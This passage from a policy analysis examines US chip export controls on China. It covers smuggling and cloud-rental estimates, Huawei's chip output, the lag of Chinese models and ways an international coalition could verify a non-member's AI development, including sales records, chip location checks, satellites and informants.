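Epoch reached the figure in two ways. First, it used indictments and news reports to count chips alleged to have left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100s. Nearly nine-tenths of these come from two sets of allegations. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean company Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, Epoch got about 530,000.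 Second, it estimated the total from the Chinese side by multiplying the number of grey-market sellers by how much each sells, and got about 700,000.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 percent of smuggled chips, with a central estimate of 25 percent based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If they had found 250,000 smuggled chips, the total would be about 310,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2.5 million at 10 percent.

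The agreement between the two methods is also weaker support than it seems, because some chips probably appear in both sets of evidence and the seller-based method borrows from earlier work at CNAS. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Customs records provide a separate way to check for smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Large-scale smuggling would produce a gap of this size, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

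By Epoch's figures, China had acquired chips equal to about 1.2 million H100s through legal imports and its own factories, so smuggling increased its computing power by a little over half. Smuggling on that scale seriously weakens the export controls, but the United States could weaken them more by loosening its own rules. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 900,000 H200s that CNAS thought the January rules would allow would give China more computing power than all the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch's central estimate.

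### Rented chips

Estimates of rented computing power are even less certain, because China's customs records don't show when a Chinese customer uses a data centre in Malaysia. The think tank IFP estimated that Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s through foreign cloud services in 2026, and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports these figures from the South China Morning Post. The forecast shows how much computing power the November rule could affect, but it would need revising if BIS enforced the rule strictly.

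*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents US computing power equal to between 670,000 and 9 million H100s. The high figure is close to all the US computing power available to rent commercially, so it is a ceiling rather than a likely value.

IFP put China's total computing power in 2026, including what it rents, at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.7 million by counting shipments, smuggling, domestic production and Western cloud access. A colleague then estimated how much computing China's AI services and training runs needed, and got 2.8 million.

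That second estimate depends heavily on how much of the time the chips are in use. ChinaTalk calculated a minimum need of about 558,000 H100s and assumed that 20 percent of China's chips were running at any moment (558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million). But it considered anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. The match with the first estimate could easily be a coincidence, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that counts of verified Chinese systems are lower bounds, because much of the country's computing infrastructure is hidden.

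### Chips made in China

China's own chips matter most for a lasting ban, because the coalition cannot cut off their supply as easily as it can stop a shipment. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their total speed, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
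| Peak speed of a leading chip, in operations per second at low precision | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its chips are much slower, so the computing power it produces is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, it is at most 6 percent.

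Huawei would produce far fewer chips without foreign parts. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, so they are better suited to processing a user's request than to generating the reply. If Huawei relied entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

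China's memory production is growing fast, but Epoch expects the speed of each chip to become the main problem. Without EUV machines, Huawei's manufacturer SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Huawei plans to make up for this by putting more silicon into each package, connecting thousands of chips into one system, and eventually stacking layers of transistors. Nvidia is doing similar things with better chips. In Epoch's optimistic case for China, which assumes a large expansion of memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 could reach 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

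Comparing peak speeds can understate or overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for some work, but Epoch still expects it to reach only 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output by that measure in 2028. Huawei's chips do worse in practice than their peak speeds suggest because its software is less mature. The comparison also leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, although they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

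A coalition that wants a halt should worry more about how many chips China can produce than about its share. In principle, chips equal to 880,000 H100s could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about 20 minutes. So controls can keep China far behind the United States and still leave it able to far exceed a limit like MIRI's.

### China's share of the world's computing power

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI. *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that uses Epoch's data, reports that the American share was between 60 and 63 percent each year from 2022 to 2024 and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips, but these were slower on average.

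These shares are based on where chips are, so a chip in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia even if a Chinese company rents it. Smuggled chips may count towards the wrong country. The shares also don't show how much of the American lead comes from the controls. American companies spend far more on AI and would probably have bought most of the world's chips anyway.

Individual data centres show a similar gap. Epoch estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

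### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months, less than they would if computing power were all that mattered. Still, Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. It also finds that open-weight models from all countries have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, which is at the low end of the UK AI Security Institute's range. That average covers a different group of models and a shorter period than the seven-month one, so it doesn't show that China is catching up.

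Some reports make the gap look much smaller. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the difference between the best American and Chinese models had fallen to 2.7 percent. That figure compares scores on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that in March the leading American model had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model had 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure means little, because the zero point on the scale is arbitrary.

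People's preferences in ordinary conversation are also a poor measure of dangerous skills. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

All these measures cover only models that companies have released or let others test, so they exclude any better model that a laboratory may be keeping to itself. They also test one copy of a model at a time. A country with sixteen times as many chips can run many more copies, which matters if thousands of AI agents are doing research or searching for weaknesses in computer systems.

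### How much of the lag comes from the controls

Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful", and says the gap is small because of Chinese talent, loopholes and the copying of American models. It competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Critics can reply that the gap has not clearly grown since 2023, despite four years of restrictions. Neither side can observe what would have happened without the controls.

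The clearest evidence of a delay is DeepSeek's attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it returned to Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also says that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

IFP puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1, or four doublings, and the lag at about 6.5 months. If each doubling contributes equally, it adds about 1.6 months. A rough estimate of the controls' share of the lag then depends on how large the advantage would have been without them. Goldman Sachs expected the largest American technology companies to spend $764 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure, and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion, according to Heffernan. If China's computing power would have been proportional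 to that spending, the American advantage would have been 7.5 to 1, and the controls account for a little under two months of the lag. But Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips. If the advantage would have been only 2 to 1, the controls account for about five months.

A delay of two to five months is useful to a government that wants to slow down briefly and test its models, but it is far less than a coalition would need for a halt lasting decades. The calculation also assumes that copying continues at today's level. Without copying, each figure would double, based on IFP's estimate of a 13-month lag.

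The controls also help Huawei find customers. According to Tom's Hardware, the company expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, though China's own restrictions on American chips are part of the reason. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could help Huawei improve its software by using its chips and reporting problems, as American laboratories have done for Nvidia. So even if withholding chips works in 2026, it may make the same policy less effective in later years.

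### How quickly the leverage fades

Better training methods gradually weaken a chip ban by reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, and a ban holds an outsider to runs of 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of what it needs. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the outsider has to wait ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years. That is about 4.2 years at the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use, and about 2.6 years at a sixfold rate.

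Estimates of g vary. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 (95 percent confidence interval: five to 14 months), or fell 2.8-fold a year. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. The last column below applies the same formula to a sixteenfold disadvantage, like China's in training compute.

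| Fall in the compute needed each year | Basis | Years for 10²⁴ to fall to 10²² | Years to offset a sixteenfold disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Ho and colleagues, slow end | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| 2.8-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 4-fold | Amodei | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 5.3-fold | Ho and colleagues, fast end | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 6-fold | Faster than any of these estimates | 2.6 | 1.5 |

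After that time, the outsider could match today's best models. In a halt, this would let it catch up with the leaders, who would otherwise still be ahead.

The sixfold row is more realistic than it may seem, because an outsider's computing power can grow while the requirement falls. IFP expects China's computing power to rise from 4.6 to 8.8 million H100s in 2027, a factor of 1.9. If the requirement also fell threefold that year, the gap would shrink by a factor of almost six. But about 65 percent of China's computing power in 2027 would come from American-designed chips, so a coalition that stopped the smuggling and renting of these chips could prevent much of this growth.

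The decay could also be slower, since an outsider working alone with few chips would probably make discoveries more slowly. If this reduced the rate to 1.5-fold a year, the hundredfold gap would last more than 11 years.

Also, some improvements help only large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the important innovations on small models and found far smaller gains than the usual estimates imply. They think much of the measured progress depends on scale. If so, an outsider limited to small runs would gain less from better methods than the table suggests.

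The coalition can't control which of these rates is right. To keep a hundredfold margin at a threefold rate, it would have to cut the compute available to outsiders by two-thirds every year. It would soon be trying to control chips that millions of people already own.

### Restrictions without an offer

The American controls have tested whether withholding chips slows China, but hardly whether it can change China's AI policy. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the October 2023 rules, it described them as a way to keep China from getting chips "critical for military advantage". The November 2026 rule cites similar concerns, including better weapons, cyberattacks and espionage. Its licence requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses, not on whether the company tests its models or limits its training runs.

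The conditions for buying H200s came closer to a bargain. According to ServerNews, exporters had to show that their sales would not leave American buyers short, Chinese customers had to have procedures for complying with export rules, and the chips had to be independently tested in the United States. But none of these conditions covered the safety of the models that the buyers would train.

The United States has offered to relax chip controls in return for things other than AI safety restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths and magnets, according to SemiAnalysis. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that American demands before and after the Shenzhen meeting included farm purchases, easier access to rare earths and the release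 of two detained Americans. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety days after his foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the new chip rule, according to Global Times (2026). The two governments apparently treated AI safety and chip controls as separate subjects. There is no public record of an American offer to relax the controls if China restricted its AI developers, though diplomats may have raised the idea in private.

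Nobody is known to have offered China chips in return for limiting its AI development, so the fact that it hasn't limited it doesn't show that such an offer would fail. The export controls have shown that Washington is willing to reopen sales for a price, and that China values some American chips enough to smuggle and rent them. But China also restricted imports of the H20 chip when it could have bought it freely, so a coalition would probably have to offer something better.

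The November rule puts conditional pressure on third countries. The Commerce Department says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A country can avoid these penalties by policing its own data centres. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The statement came shortly before BIS released the rule, so the rule itself can't be credited, but disclosure is the kind of modest change that a country dependent on American chips might accept.

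## What a coalition can see of an outsider's AI work

A coalition that ties penalties to an outsider's conduct has to find out what the outsider is doing, usually without the outsider's help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal technical methods for verification do not exist yet, but that physical access to data centres can often take their place. An outsider can refuse that access. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to foreign inspectors held up arms control in the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and spies. Satellites can find large data centres, as they found missile silos, but they can't show what the chips inside are computing.

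Scher and colleagues rate 11 ways of finding hidden AI chips. At least three work only if the outsider cooperates: making owners report their chips, inspecting buildings, and paying owners to move chips to monitored sites.

### Sales and customs records

Sales records show how many chips a country has bought and who bought them. The coalition can get these records without the outsider's permission, because the sellers are mostly in member states. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip designers, distributors and server manufacturers, and expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through traceable channels. They rate these records very useful for clusters of every size from 16 chips to 100,000. Data centres also need other specialised components, so suppliers' documents could help reveal a hidden site, according to *Verifying International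 Agreements on AI* (2025).

A coalition that tries to trace chips to an outsider often loses track of them at a reseller. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the usual smuggling method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, also traced restricted chips to China through purchases by universities. Customs records can show that two countries' figures don't match, but not where the missing chips went. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to China remains very uncertain. Foreign sales records also omit any chips that the outsider makes itself.

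### Chips that report where they are

A location check can track a chip after it is sold. A trusted server sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a code that proves its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. From the nearest part of mainland China, about 1,900 kilometres away, a reply would take at least 19 milliseconds, and a smuggler could delay it further but not speed it up.

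IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that the method would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found it more cost-effective than physical inspections but recommends doing a few inspections as well.

Location verification has several weaknesses. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, it shows little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers often divert them. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone who holds a chip might extract its secret key. A decoy in Malaysia could then use the key to respond to location checks in place of a chip in China. They propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead, which worked in small tests. Chips already in use would need a software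 update, and their owners could decline it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an insecure check would help officials decide where to look first.

At a site that inspectors can't enter, the location check works only as long as the owner lets the chips respond. A government that wanted to hide its chips could disconnect them. The coalition would learn that the chips had stopped responding, which might be reason enough to stop selling that government more, but it would not learn where they were.

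The US Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would also require chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

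The act as drafted would accept inspections, company attestations or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Attestations would be the weakest of these because companies can lie, as Toshiba Machine did to the Japanese government.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they never put it in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to run its location software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia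 has not disclosed any penalty for refusing the software, which covers more than 100,000 chips (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). By comparison, Nvidia makes millions of AI chips a year.

### Checks on cloud customers

Hoefer (2025) points out in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. The American rule of November 2026 is meant to fill this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), companies that supply chips to a foreign data centre should keep records of how it checks its customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't provide this information, the authorities will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced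 AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies.

These checks can reveal an outsider's work abroad, and a coalition could learn more by asking how many chips each customer used and for how long. But front companies can hide the real customer, and the checks reveal nothing about data centres the outsider runs at home.

### Satellite images and power use

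A coalition can use satellites to look for large AI data centers without the outsider's permission. Scher and colleagues at MIRI note that a site with more than 10,000 H100s usually takes up a lot of land, has its own electrical substation and gives off enough heat to stand out in infrared images. Power lines are another sign. An outsider could bury them, but the digging would probably show up in satellite images.

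One H100 uses about 700 watts. If the cooling and the rest of the equipment together use another 700, the total is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The table below also assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The MIRI paper assumes 10¹⁵, so it gives two years, not five, for the smallest cluster to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100s | Power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Satellite images, as Scher and colleagues rate them |
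|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 495 years | Not useful |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 290 days | 79 years | Not useful |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years | Somewhat useful |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 290 days | Very useful |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days | Very useful |

If an outsider starts a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips, the coalition has more than nine months to notice the site, confirm what it is and put pressure on the government. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the same chips takes three days and would probably finish before anyone had compared satellite pictures of the site. The coalition can't respond to a run that short, so it has to find the data centre during construction and object to the unmonitored chips themselves. The MIRI draft does this by banning large clusters outside declared sites. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, closer to the reporting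 threshold that Belfield describes, would be much easier to enforce from outside.

A cluster of 16 chips would need five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the coalition would see almost no sign of it in that time because the cluster uses less power than one fast charger for electric cars. Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are the hardest for the coalition to deal with, because they can complete the same run in one to ten months and an ordinary factory could use as much power.

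Even 10,000 chips could be hard to notice inside a facility that already uses a lot of power. A large aluminium smelter uses hundreds of megawatts, so a data centre hidden inside one might increase its power use by only a few percent. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every smelter, which is sensible in a member state but impossible in a country that keeps inspectors out.

Their timetable for member states shows how much harder it would be to find clusters in an outsider country. With full cooperation, they expect to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years. Under their faster assumption about chip speed, each deadline is roughly how long a cluster of that size would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so any delay would let some clusters reach it before they are found.

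### Spies, whistleblowers and missing researchers

The researchers, technicians and suppliers who help build and run a data centre might reveal what it is for, which satellites cannot show. Katzke and Futerman think an ASI project would probably have to be so large that it could not be kept secret. Intelligence agencies can also watch the black market in chips. Scher and colleagues rate this as very useful for finding clusters of between 16 and 10,000 chips.

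None of this requires inspectors, but intelligence can be badly wrong. Before 1991, foreign intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. In 2002 the American and British governments claimed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and after the invasion their own search teams found that it did not. A coalition that acted on secret evidence would have to persuade members who remembered these mistakes.

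Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for finding hidden clusters of 16 or more chips. The US Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected and protect them from being fired, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill could help the coalition find smugglers, but it offers little to an engineer at a secret laboratory abroad, because the United States can't fine a foreign government in the same way or protect the engineer from prison.

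Whistleblowers can reveal secret work, but they may do so years late and at great personal risk. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear plant, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper. Israel had probably had nuclear weapons for almost two decades by then. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu, and he spent 18 years in prison.

The movement of researchers can be an earlier sign. If several leading specialists leave their universities, stop publishing and move to the same town, they may be working on something secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. A coalition could watch for similar gaps in AI research. But AI companies already keep much of their research secret, and specialists can join a foreign project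 remotely.

### What stays hidden

Algorithmic research is probably the hardest work to detect, because a few people can do much of it on a small cluster. It also shortens the time available to detect everything else. If a better method cut the computation needed for a model by a factor of ten, the 290-day run on 10,000 chips would take 29 days. The MIRI draft relies heavily on interviews to enforce its research ban, which an outsider would not allow. The coalition can best hope to detect research on methods that help only at large scale, because these would have to be tested on a cluster large enough to see. Gundlach and colleagues think many methods are of this kind.

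An outsider could also spread a training run over many sites. If it split 10,000 chips evenly among 100 buildings, each would draw 140 kilowatts and none would stand out from above. The chips would need to exchange results over slower links. If that halved their speed, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 580 days, and the run of 10²⁴ about six. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on chips spread over three continents, using roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP. The run was far below the frontier, but it showed that the method works. Sales records would be the coalition's best way to detect such a run, since an outsider needs just as many chips however it arranges them.

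The coalition would find it even harder to see how an outsider uses models that already exist. A data centre looks the same from above whether its models are answering customers' questions, looking for weaknesses in foreign computer systems or doing AI research. Scher and colleagues would begin by checking whether chips are training models or running them, but they expect this to require continuing physical access for inspectors. A model inside a drone doesn't need a data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects detailed rules for such devices to face severe political obstacles even between governments that want an agreement.

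### Secrets and repression

Hoefer argues that a chip-tracking system would give hackers a new target and could reveal sensitive locations. Other governments are already suspicious of American chips. In 2025 China accused Nvidia of building location tracking and remote shutdown into its chips (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids kill switches, but the text it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the act as requiring them. A later law could still require them. Foster plans to propose next year that every advanced chip be required to verify a licence before it goes online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Scher and colleagues also suggest, as one option, kill switches that would let the United States and China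 shut down each other's clusters. A government that bought chips with such a switch would have good reason to worry about a shutdown as well as about its secrets.

The Oxford report on verification describes how special hardware in data centres and a jointly trusted facility could together confirm that a country was keeping the rules without revealing the details of its work. An outsider would have to let the coalition install the hardware, so this can't replace spying on a country that refuses. The coalition could offer this privacy as a reason to join, since a country that stayed out would be spied on anyway.

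The danger of repression is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the current race creates more, because governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance and police-state oppression. Their limit of 16 H100s would also exempt most people's computers.

This defence is good for tracking chips but weaker for tracking researchers. A government that keeps lists of AI experts, questions them and rewards colleagues who inform on them could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders describe reporting hidden chips as a patriotic duty. In an outsider country, a campaign to recruit informants could give the government an excuse to watch all its scientists more closely.

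The least intrusive methods, such as checking sales records and satellite images, work best on large data centres. Finding a few hundred smuggled chips or a secret research group requires watching people. If better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a dangerous model, the coalition will have to rely more on informants and less on satellites.
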